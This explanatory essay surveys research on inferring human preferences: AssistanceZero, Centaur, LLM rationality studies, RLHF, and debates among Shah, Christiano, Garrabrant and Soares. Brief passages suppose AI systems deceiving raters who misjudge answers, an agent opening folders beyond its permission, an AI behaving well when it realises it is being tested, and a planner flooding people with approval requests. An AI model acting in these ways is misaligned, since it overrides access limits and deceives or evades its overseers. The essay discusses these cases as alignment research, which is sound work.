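*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a system can help people rather than just match them. Its assistance game is set in a simplified version of Minecraft, where a person can see the blueprint of a house but the assistant can't. They gain a point for each block either of them correctly places or removes, and lose one for each mistake. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

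Standard reinforcement learning barely worked because the assistant's early guesses mostly lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead separates inference from planning. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next action from what has happened so far, and a search procedure uses those predictions to choose the assistant's moves. With a simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158, while the best version of the standard method built 7% and cut them to 191.

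The researchers also trained two assistants by imitation. One predicted what the builder would do next, much as code-completion tools do. The other learned to copy an expert human assistant. In tests with a different simulated person, each built less than 3% of the house, compared with 26% for AssistanceZero.

Finally, 16 real people each built a house alone, with the second imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. On a five-point scale, they rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they liked how it learned from corrections. For example, if someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero would break the others.

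AssistanceZero needs a simulated person to train with, so the researchers could also compare models of human behavior. In the table, lower prediction error means the model assigned higher probability to what real people did.

| Human model | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Near-optimal planner | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of people | 1.89 | 41% |
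| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The two models in the tradition of standard IRL predicted people badly and produced the worst assistants. Imitation combined with planning produced the best assistants, even though pure imitation predicted single actions slightly better. Replacing the standard assumptions with something much more useful took only 18 recordings of five people, which gives some support to the view that data can fix a misspecified human model.

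However, the researchers had told those five people which house to build. The imitation model therefore learned from actions paired with known goals, and any block outside the blueprint was by definition a mistake. Shah and colleagues' learner had the same kind of help when it received the true rewards for some of its mazes. Someone who designs a house while building it has no blueprint, so an observer can't be sure whether a crooked wall is intentional.

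### Better predictions of people

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in *Centaur* (2024) and published a revised paper in *Nature* in 2025. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, and trained it further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks. Even a critic, Pirolli, credits it in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) with outperforming the best specialised model for every task.

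Pirolli objects to what Centaur's creators concluded from its results. They first presented Centaur as a unified model of human cognition, but toned down this claim in the published version. Pirolli thinks Centaur leads towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also praises the results but raises theoretical concerns about Centaur, whose creators took its match with human behaviour as a sign of some deeper match with human thinking.

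Centaur can predict a person's choice without separating their preferences from their mistakes, which IRL needs to do. It roughly implements part of Christiano's hypothetical lookup table, and as he argued, accurate prediction alone leads only to imitation.

Language models get better at predicting people as they advance, at least before developers turn them into assistants. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this on almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people. They compared *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions, reason or handle images. In the Qwen family, each new generation of base models predicted people better than the last. But the further training made predictions worse in almost every comparison, and the gap between a base model and its instruction-following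 version grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

One possible reason is that base models pick up people's biases and rules of thumb from text, and training for correct answers then overwrites them. If so, developers are removing knowledge that a learner needs to recognise human mistakes. Further training doesn't always do this damage. Centaur's extra training improved its predictions by 0.28 standard deviations even on tasks it had not seen, though that training was specifically on human behaviour.

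Binz and colleagues gave the models facts about each participant, such as age, nationality and questionnaire answers, but this changed the accuracy of predictions about that person by no more than 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. An assistant that has to learn one person's values will need more information than this.

### Models that expect people to be rational

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems about gambles. For example, someone might choose between a certain $5 and a 50% chance of $10. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with the option of highest expected value and with people's actual choices. These results are for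 predictions the models made after reasoning step by step.

| Model | Correlation with highest expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People's own choices | 0.48 | – |

The larger Llama model predicted people better than the smaller one did. The GPT-4 models came much closer to expected value but predicted people little or no better than the larger Llama model did. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers came closer to what people had chosen.

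Assuming that people maximise expected value can distort an inferred reward. Suppose someone pays $2 for a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million, which has an expected value of $1. The buyer may be giving the small chance of winning too much weight, as people often do. A learner that makes this assumption will instead infer that the buyer gets at least $1 worth of fun from holding the ticket.

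Liu and colleagues also tested inference in the other direction. The models ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. For instance, giving up two other candies for it suggests a stronger liking than taking it when nothing else is on offer. More capable models ranked the choices more as people did. For candies, the correlation with people's rankings was 0.66 for the smallest model and 0.97 for GPT-4o.

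But people also overestimate how rational others are. Their rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a rational model that assumes Boltzmann choice and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An engineer who judged a model's inferences by whether they seemed sensible would therefore tend to approve its mistakes. The experiment did not record what the choosers wanted, so it measured agreement between observers rather than accuracy.

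These were 2024 models, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that language models follow expected utility theory more closely when they reason before answering, but it tests the models' own choices rather than their predictions of people. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared simulated lottery choices with real ones and found that both GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, were more cautious than people. But o1-mini came closer to people than GPT-4o did, so more reasoning doesn't always make a model worse at imitating them.

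### Inferring what a person cares about

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of nine language models with the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options. All of these doctors happen to be family doctors, so an assistant could infer that the patient wants either clear explanations or family doctors.

Nine models each saw 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user, in which a moral value always went together with a superficial feature. For example, the user might always choose an option that avoided harm and used formal language over one that favoured justice and used informal language. The models then had to predict the user's choice when the features were swapped. On average, they followed the value only 30% of the time, and every model did so less often than chance. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller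 ones. Explicit instructions to follow the deeper value helped somewhat, but the scores stayed below chance.

More computing power couldn't have determined which explanation was right in those examples, because both fit every choice equally well. The score therefore measures which explanation a model picks by default. Ashkinaze and colleagues count the moral value as correct, and the people they surveyed mostly agreed about which features were deep and which were shallow. Counting the moral value as correct is a reasonable normative assumption, but the larger models did not make it on their own. The benchmark also includes no user mistakes, since the imaginary user always chose consistently.

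*GRAIL* (2026) comes closer to studying flawed behaviour. Its agents move through a small grid world, reaching their goals efficiently but habitually favouring certain paths. If the favoured paths to two goals start the same way, a method that assumes simple optimality can't tell the goals apart. GRAIL could distinguish them after training on ten trips to each goal, but its designers, like the Minecraft researchers, had labelled those examples with the right goals.

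*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers preferences and decision errors together from how language models play strategic games. The researchers told each model what to prioritize, so they could compare the inferred preferences with the intended ones. The method recovered broad priorities, but the exact weights varied between models and games. The preferences that the models stated when asked directly did not consistently explain how they played. Nobody yet knows whether the method would work as well on people, whose errors may be quite different.

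A learner can also ask the user questions. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that language models could generally discover a user's unstated preferences through conversation, although their success varied greatly between tasks. Another language model played the user, so the test doesn't show how the models would handle a person who gives confused answers or doesn't know what they want.

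### Why training on comparisons is also reward inference

Developers of AI assistants already ask people directly what they prefer, on a large scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developers then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) explains that RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) both learn from human input, but IRL uses demonstrations and RLHF uses preferences.

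The usual human model in RLHF is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

P(person prefers A) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

This is the Boltzmann model for a choice between two options, with β fixed at 1. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded comparisons as likely as possible.

Comparisons can reveal things that ordinary behaviour leaves out. For example, asking which of two flights is better, one with uncomfortable passengers or one with dead passengers, would settle what the recordings of Armstrong's pilot left open. Comparisons also rely on a normative assumption, because developers choose to treat people's judgements about which answer is better as evidence of what those people value.

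RLHF still has the same problem as the driver who is more careful about some choices than others. Suppose raters agree 95% of the time about which of two answers is more polite, but pick the correct answer only 60% of the time on a technical question they can't judge well. The Bradley–Terry model gives politeness an advantage of ln(95/5) ≈ 2.94 and correctness an advantage of ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. The reward model therefore gives politeness about seven times as much weight as correctness, even if the raters would care far more about the correct answer if they could recognise it. Asking them to compare a polite wrong answer with a rude right one doesn't help much, because they still can't reliably tell which is right.

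More raters would make these percentages more precise but wouldn't remove the error. Laidlaw and colleagues also point out that raters can mistake an unhelpful answer for a helpful one, which gives an assistant a reason to deceive them. They propose assistance games as a replacement for RLHF, but they compared AssistanceZero only with imitation because standard RLHF is hard to apply to their game. Their results therefore don't show whether AssistanceZero or RLHF would serve the builders better.

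### What a language model's knowledge of values proves

In 2023, AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had already made progress on telling good outcomes from bad ones, a problem that some alignment researchers had expected to be very hard. GPT-4 could judge ordinary situations about as well as most people, and anyone could ask it for its judgement. This suggested to him that developers would soon have a function they could use for this purpose. He did not claim that an AI which knew human values would also pursue them.

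Yudkowsky and others replied that they had never doubted an advanced AI would understand people. They thought the hard part was getting it to act on that understanding. An accurate model of human values doesn't make those values the system's goals, just as a good model of chemistry doesn't make it care about molecules.

The argument is partly about what Yudkowsky had claimed earlier. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. In the essay *Magical Categories* (2008), he wrote that the real problem was communication, because no training data can fully convey a category such as "good". Barnett's reading is therefore understandable, since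 success at learning the category is relevant if learning it was part of the difficulty.

Barnett's critics answer that Yudkowsky's machine would know what its designers meant but would still pursue whatever its training had rewarded. They also doubt that language models understand goodness as fully as Barnett's argument needs, since people's values change when they reflect on them. Yudkowsky had warned in 2008 that an AI would naturally learn to predict what people approve of, including what they approve of because they were bribed or deceived.

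Barnett's evidence weakens one part of the case against IRL. Text contains information that behaviour alone lacks, including people's opinions about which actions are mistakes. A language model that reads about the woman who regrets eating cake will probably say that she wants to keep to her diet, because it has learned how people talk about temptation. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem still holds, because someone has to decide to trust what people say about their mistakes, but developers no longer have to write out every normative assumption by hand.

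Turning this knowledge into a reward is harder. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six language models judge how a person would value flights, apartments and hotels. If the person would pay $200 for one room and $150 for another, they should be willing to pay $50 to switch from the second to the first. The models' answers often violated this kind of consistency by large amounts. No single utility function could reproduce them, so a planner that used these judgements would have to select which ones to rely on.

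Even an AI system with an accurate model of what people want may not reliably act on it, which is the distinction Barnett's critics draw. Suppose a company allows an AI agent to open only one folder of files. The agent can explain exactly what it may open, but in tests it sometimes opens other folders to finish a task sooner.

### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies measured how the error in a reward inferred from real people's flawed behaviour changes as the learner becomes more powerful. Barnes and colleagues studied millions of real people but had no separate evidence of what they wanted. Laidlaw and colleagues assigned their builders' goals, so they knew what the builders wanted. No study followed a learner long enough to see whether it changed the preferences it was learning.

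A better test might use pension savers, who often make choices they later regret. Small and large models would use each saver's decisions before any advice to infer what the saver wants. The savers would then spend several weeks with a good adviser and choose again, and the researchers would compare the inferred preferences with those later choices. They would separately score how well each model predicted the original decisions. If weak inference is the problem, larger models should do better on both scores. If a limit argument is right, the models' predictions could keep improving while their inferences stayed wrong. The researchers could also have a planner invest according to each inferred reward, and check whether stronger planning made the savers better or worse off.

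Even this experiment would need the normative assumption that savers' choices after good advice show what they want better than their choices before it. A model could match the later choices perfectly and still be wrong about what someone wants if that person had only given in to a persuasive adviser.

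## What each diagnosis implies for research on human preferences

Nobody has run the pension experiment, so what researchers choose to work on depends largely on which diagnosis they believe.

If IRL fails only because learners are weak, the remaining work is ordinary machine learning: faster planners, networks that find their own features, and records of human behavior that cover more situations. Researchers should test each new method against existing ones, as Armstrong's critic demanded. Companies will do much of this anyway, because predicting what people want more accurately improves their products. A safety researcher who accepts this diagnosis might focus on the period before learners are good enough, when a system may act on a reward it has inferred incorrectly.

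If IRL also fails with unlimited data and computing power, research should prioritize what Christiano calls the residual, which ordinary progress won't supply. Rohin Shah's *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018) lists several ways to work on it. Researchers can assume a specific kind of mistake, such as hyperbolic discounting, and accept that the assumption will be somewhat wrong. They can study how the brain plans. They can also write down assumptions that people already share, such as that regret is bad, or that what people say and what they do should mostly agree. The learner then needs a rule for when words and actions conflict, as they do for Christiano's dieter. Shah knew of no research on such rules but was optimistic about it.

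A commenter on Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) suggested that the AI first ask people how they want to live while they work out their values, and then learn those values only from people living that way. Shah replied that this also contains an error model, in which people can be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. The commenter agreed, and thought they were almost certainly wrong about that too. They wanted AI systems to leave their values alone only because they didn't know how to let one argue with them safely. *New year, new research agenda post* proposes modelling people in a way that includes their preferences about how to be modelled.

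If the danger is planning power, researchers should look for ways to limit optimisation. Shah's main example is the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top few per cent of options instead of taking the one with the highest score. In the earlier example of holiday itineraries, where one score in 1,000 has a huge error, a planner that compared 10,000 itineraries and took the highest score ended up with an itinerary worth about 0.

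| Picks at random from | Badly scored itineraries among these | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| The top 10% | 1% | 1.74 |
| The top 1% | 10% | 2.43 |
| The top 0.1% | Nearly all | About 0 |

These averages don't get worse as the planner compares more itineraries. But the designers have to choose the percentage, so they need a rough idea of how common the huge errors are, and nobody has that for human values. Shah doesn't consider uncertainty about the reward a substitute, for much the same reason Yudkowsky gave in the problem of fully updated deference.

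If the danger is influence, the system needs a learning process it can't steer, like that of the counterfactual agent that pursued whatever the mother would have said. A commenter on Shah's list of future directions added that other people's AI systems might also try to manipulate a user. To protect the user from them, an assistant has to distinguish manipulation from honest argument, which the commenter thought was nearly as hard as learning to do philosophy.

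### Robustness to scale

Researchers can also ask how a proposal would behave if the AI turned out stronger or weaker than expected. *Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes three versions of this question.

A proposal is *robust to scaling up* if it doesn't depend on the system being too weak to do certain things. Garrabrant suggests testing for this by imagining that the system really did maximise its objective. For example, designers might add restrictions so that the easiest way to reach a goal has a side effect they like. A stronger system finds a way around the restrictions, and the side effect disappears. The content recommender that improved matters until all four of its numbers reached 5 would also fail this test. Taylor et al. (2016) similarly consider a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it works only because the system doesn't know some fact it could discover,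 or can't think of some strategy.

A proposal is *robust to scaling down* if it doesn't depend on the system being powerful enough. Garrabrant's example is a system that predicts people and takes only the actions that the predicted people would approve of. This works as intended if the predictions are perfect, but errors can multiply when the system builds many predictions on top of each other, for instance by predicting what someone would say after consulting an adviser whom it also has to predict. If each prediction is right 99% of the time and one error spoils the result, a chain of 100 predictions is right only about 37% of the time. The system can then end up pursuing a seemingly random goal. Garrabrant accepts that any system will stop working if it is weak enough, but designers may be able to make it fail gracefully.

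A weak-learner argument is that IRL isn't robust to scaling down, while a limit argument is that scaling up won't make it work, and both can be true of the same method.

*Robustness to relative scale* means that a proposal doesn't depend on its parts being about equally powerful. Suppose one part of a system suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the first becomes much stronger, it may find plans that exploit the second one's weaknesses. Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, doubted that this was as fundamental as the other two. He saw no general reason to expect the parts to differ much in power, especially when developers train both in the same way. His view is reasonable for two copies of one network, but less so for IRL, where a planner can practise continuously in simulation while the learner has to wait for evidence from people. For example, the assistant that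 bought a year of takeaway based on three days of data had a strong planner and a weak learner.

Garrabrant worries about proposals that lack these properties because he thinks AI is still early on its growth curve, so large jumps in capability could come quickly. He also admits that robustness is very hard to achieve, and that people may have to rely on systems without it and be careful not to push them too far.

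Shimi at first saw little point in asking about scaling down, since nobody had a proposal that worked even for a perfect system. He later decided that the question was about *reductions*, which are arguments that solving one problem perfectly would solve all the others. Two examples are "learn what people want, then have the AI pursue it" and the claim that AI would be safe if researchers could read everything inside it. Each argument may hold if researchers can learn what people want, or read the AI's internals, almost perfectly, but tools that are only very good would miss things, and then the argument would no longer apply.

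When a commenter asked how any approach could survive flaws in its own execution, Shimi answered that he wasn't asking for that. He objected that a reduction replaces a hard problem with an extremely ambitious version of another one, and that the reasons to expect success at that version are too weak to justify dropping the alternatives.

Even if a learner with unlimited data would recover human values, real learners will stop short of that. Skalse and Abate's theorem on discounting shows that an error of 0.01 in one number can be enough to lose the guarantee. Researchers who expect progress to fix IRL therefore still have to show that a learner that has nearly recovered human values is nearly safe.

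### Unlimited computing power first, or small systems first

The two sides also disagree about method. *MIRI's Approach* (2015), an essay by Nate Soares for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues for starting with the assumption of unlimited computing power. It divides open problems in AI into those that people could solve by brute force with a big enough computer and those that they couldn't solve even then. Deep learning makes progress on the first kind. MIRI works on the second, where it prefers problems that ordinary AI research won't solve and that nobody could safely leave to a machine.

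Soares's example is a computer the size of Jupiter with one simple goal, to make as much diamond as possible. If the goal were instead to get a high score from a box that nobody could tamper with, programmers would know how to pursue it. The computer could use a version of Solomonoff induction to predict the box's scores, then choose the actions with the highest predicted scores. It would never need to look inside the programs that made the predictions.

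Diamond is harder because no box displays how much of it there is. The computer has to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world, and a program that only predicts observations has no part labelled "carbon". The computer also has to keep identifying diamond after it learns that atoms consist of smaller particles. Christiano made much the same objection to Cannell's slot for the utility function.

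Soares compares this work to the history of chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no calculating machine could play chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching every line of play. Deep Blue beat the world champion almost half a century later without searching every line, but its programmers used the same basic ideas. Soares thinks that someone who knew only what Poe knew would not have been ready to write a practical chess program.

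Cannell objected in the comments on MIRI's essay that unlimited computing power could make the problem harder, because it tempts researchers to have the system predict the far future, which branches endlessly, and then define what is good in every branch. Children instead start with a small model of the world and simple values, and extend both together. Soares replied that a system can always leave spare computing power unused. Another commenter thought the power itself was harmless but that researchers who assumed it might look in the wrong place for a solution. On this view, the puzzle about diamond and smaller particles arises because an unlimited system has a single, most accurate model of the world. A limited system switches between several models, and anyone who builds a capable AI will have to make that switching work anyway.

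Soares and Cannell also drew different lessons from the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules. Soares said that the systems' builders could have concluded that the world was too messy for anything better, until Judea Pearl and others developed a general way to represent uncertain causes and effects. He suspected that AI still lacked several tools of that kind. Cannell, however, said that the new methods quickly replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, while hand-written rules continued to dominate elsewhere.

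Cannell made the case for experimenting on small systems at the end of the 2015 thread where he argued with Christiano. The programs that did well at sorting photographs into thousands of categories were developed from ones that read handwritten digits decades earlier. By contrast, he knew of no great practical insights from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He expected AI safety to develop as image recognition had, through experiments on gradually larger systems.

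Another commenter in that thread answered that only the theoretical approach might eventually provide guarantees. Without them, nobody can be confident about an AI that finds strategies or reaches situations far outside its tests. It might realize that it is being tested and behave well to get released. Soares's essay has an example of what tests can miss. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that produces a regular oscillating signal. The search found a design that worked as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulated circuit board that left out radio waves would not have revealed this.

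Cannell doubted that guarantees were possible for anything so complex. Engineers can prove useful things about a bridge, he said, but less about an airplane or a city. He thought AI only needed to be safer than people. He planned to raise AI systems of human-level intelligence in a simulated world with medieval knowledge or less, then move the designs that behaved well into more modern simulations. Being safer than people seemed a low standard to the other commenter, who considered most humans terribly unsafe. But the commenter also feared that theory would arrive too late and wanted researchers to pursue both theory and simulation.

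Research on human preferences has benefited from both imagining unlimited resources and experimenting on small systems. Christiano's lookup table and the theorem by Mindermann and Armstrong come from imagining unlimited resources, and no experiment on a small system could have established that more data won't separate preferences from mistakes. But the theorem doesn't show which assumptions to add. Shah and his colleagues had to test theirs in mazes to learn how well they worked. Assuming unlimited resources also hides practical failures. Shah's imaginary learner can put people in simulated worlds with fake memories and observe what they do. He notes that this removes a danger any real learner would face, that a learned reward stops being valid in new situations.

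### Asking for less

Researchers who accept the limit argument don't have to solve the whole problem. Christiano's *Ambitious vs narrow value learning* distinguishes two ways an AI could learn what people want. An *ambitious* learner works out someone's preferences about the very long term. It could keep pursuing their goals if they died tomorrow, and its plans for the next few years might look nothing like theirs. A *narrow* learner finds out, for example, that they want to make an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without creating new ones. It corrects only the kinds of errors that they would recognise as errors.

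Ambitious learning has to settle questions on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how much weight to give other people's welfare. Christiano doubts that there is always a single answer to what someone wants. Narrow learning doesn't need one, because where preferences are unclear, the AI only has to do as well as the person would, plus make improvements that people would reliably accept.

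Christiano raises the objection that a sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and that people will eventually want to use those plans. He replies that people already know some things they want whatever their final goals turn out to be, such as more resources, a better understanding of the world and control over their AI systems. An AI could use all its ingenuity to pursue these. It could also help people think by removing mistakes that go against their own short-term aims. Someone comparing pensions, for example, wants to get the arithmetic right whatever they want the money for. People with good assistants may also be able to make very sophisticated plans themselves.

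Keeping people in control depends on the AI learning what control means. If it learns that people are in control when they click "approve", and it is a strong planner, it could send them more requests than they can read and still count them as in control. Narrow learning avoids the hardest questions about values, but optimising a slightly wrong reward is still dangerous.

Shah uses the term a little differently in *What is narrow value learning?* (2019). He defines it as learning to produce the behaviour people want in some domain, without any guarantee about how the AI will behave in new circumstances. The domain may be as small as someone's taste in food or as large as their life goals. The AI can still become better than its teachers, because people can often judge behaviour they couldn't produce themselves. Shah classes nearly all research on learning preferences, including most IRL,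 as narrow.

One commenter noticed that Shah's definition includes simple imitation and Christiano's doesn't. Shah agreed, but thought that an imitator would need to learn people's intermediate goals to do well. Another commenter gave a reason to prefer IRL to imitation when the learner is weak. Suppose a person does X half the time and Y the other half, and the learner can reproduce X but not Y. An imitator will try Y half the time and fail. An IRL learner infers that X must be reasonably good, since the person keeps choosing it, and sticks to X.

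### Matching research to failures

The table sets out what greater power does to each failure and which research addresses it.

| Failure | Does inference power reduce it? | Does planning power worsen it? | Research that addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data, or a planner that approximates badly | Yes | Yes, until inference improves | Better algorithms, more data |
| A feature missing from the reward | Often, if the learner can find and test new features | Yes, if the feature competes for resources with others | Learning features, asking people, updating the reward |
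| Several rewards fit the same behaviour | Only if it brings new kinds of evidence | Yes, where those rewards disagree | Varied environments, experiments, comparisons |
| Mistakes look like preferences | Not without normative assumptions | Yes | Error models, normative assumptions, narrow value learning |
| The human model is slightly wrong | Partly, but a small error can still matter | Yes | Sensitivity analysis, limits on possible rewards |
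| The system is sure of a wrong reward | No, and it can make this worse | Yes | Calibrated uncertainty, milder optimisation, reliable shutdown |
| The system steers its own evidence | No | Yes, by giving it more ways to do so | Learning processes it can't influence |

More planning power can worsen every failure in the table, so work on limiting optimisation is useful whichever diagnosis is right. But work on normative assumptions is useful only if the limit argument is at least partly right.

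### What researchers fund and pursue now

The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives some idea of current priorities. It began in 2025 with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) put the fund at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It also announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. Griffin's *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (2026) reports that the projects range from mathematics and learning theory to economics and cognitive science.

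UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* aims to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, even if they try to, and to design systems that don't try. Neither goal requires a complete account of what people value. Many of the project's more detailed questions are about *scalable oversight*, which means helping people supervise AI whose work they can't easily check, for example by having AI systems debate each other, though UK AISI acknowledges that it has worked out other areas in less detail. Garrabrant's question about relative scale applies to debate, because a debater that becomes much stronger than its opponent or judge may win with bad arguments.

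UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the fund's plans, lists a wrong reward, unfamiliar inputs, hostile prompts and failures of human oversight as reasons a system that did well in training might act unsafely later. The government had said there would be a second round of grants, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* has closed to applications, and the institute thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It expects to offer other academic grants.

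Joar Skalse works on reward learning more directly. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025), he says he aims to build a theoretical foundation for the whole field, so that designers can know which methods are reliable. His theorems with Abate on misspecification are part of this work. He reports substantial progress and thinks most of his questions could soon be fully answered. Designers would then know how accurate a human model has to be, but not which normative assumptions to make.
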